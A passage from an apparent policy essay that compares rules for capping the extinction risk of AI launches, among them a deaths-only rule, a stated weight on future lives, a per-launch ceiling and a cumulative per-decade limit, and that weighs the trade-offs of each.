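The deaths-only rule is the easiest to introduce because regulators already use similar calculations and wouldn't have to decide whether unborn people count. But it treats extinction as exactly ten times as bad as the smaller disaster, which few people on either side of Parfit's comparison would accept if they expected humanity to recover from the smaller one. The rule also allows more risk when the estimated benefits are larger. A rule that counts only deaths can be much stricter if it leaves out benefits, as Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year did.

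Stating a weight makes the disagreement explicit and lets a legislature revise it. But the weight means little without an estimate of how many people will live later. At a weight of 1%, the limit for this launch is 16% with 10¹¹ later lives and one in a million with 10¹⁷, so a developer and its critics could agree on the weight and still disagree about the future population. A legislature could avoid this by stating how many times worse extinction is than the deaths of everyone alive. At 3.5 times, the limit would be 6.4% whatever the estimate of future lives. Someone who believes that the badness of extinction grows with the length of the future would see this as arbitrary, but citizens could understand the number and vote on it.

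A separate ceiling lets people who disagree about theory support the same rule. Some may accept 0.1% because they count later people, others because they don't trust developers' promises of longer lives, and others because they are very averse to risk. But the ceiling ignores what happens if the launch doesn't go ahead. If a launch with a 0.2% risk would end a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, waiting for more than about two years would be more dangerous than launching, but the ceiling would forbid the launch. In Forethought's example of a choice about a world government, a 0.1% ceiling would also rule out keeping a 1% extinction risk, even though removing that risk would make the future worse overall. A regulator could allow exceptions for steps that reduce total extinction risk, but every developer would then have a reason to claim that its launch qualified.

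A ceiling on each launch also does not limit the number of launches. If companies made ten launches a year, each with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction within 40 years would be about 33%. To prevent that, the ceiling would have to limit the total risk from all launches over a period, such as 0.1% per decade, and governments would have to agree how to divide that allowance among competing companies and countries.
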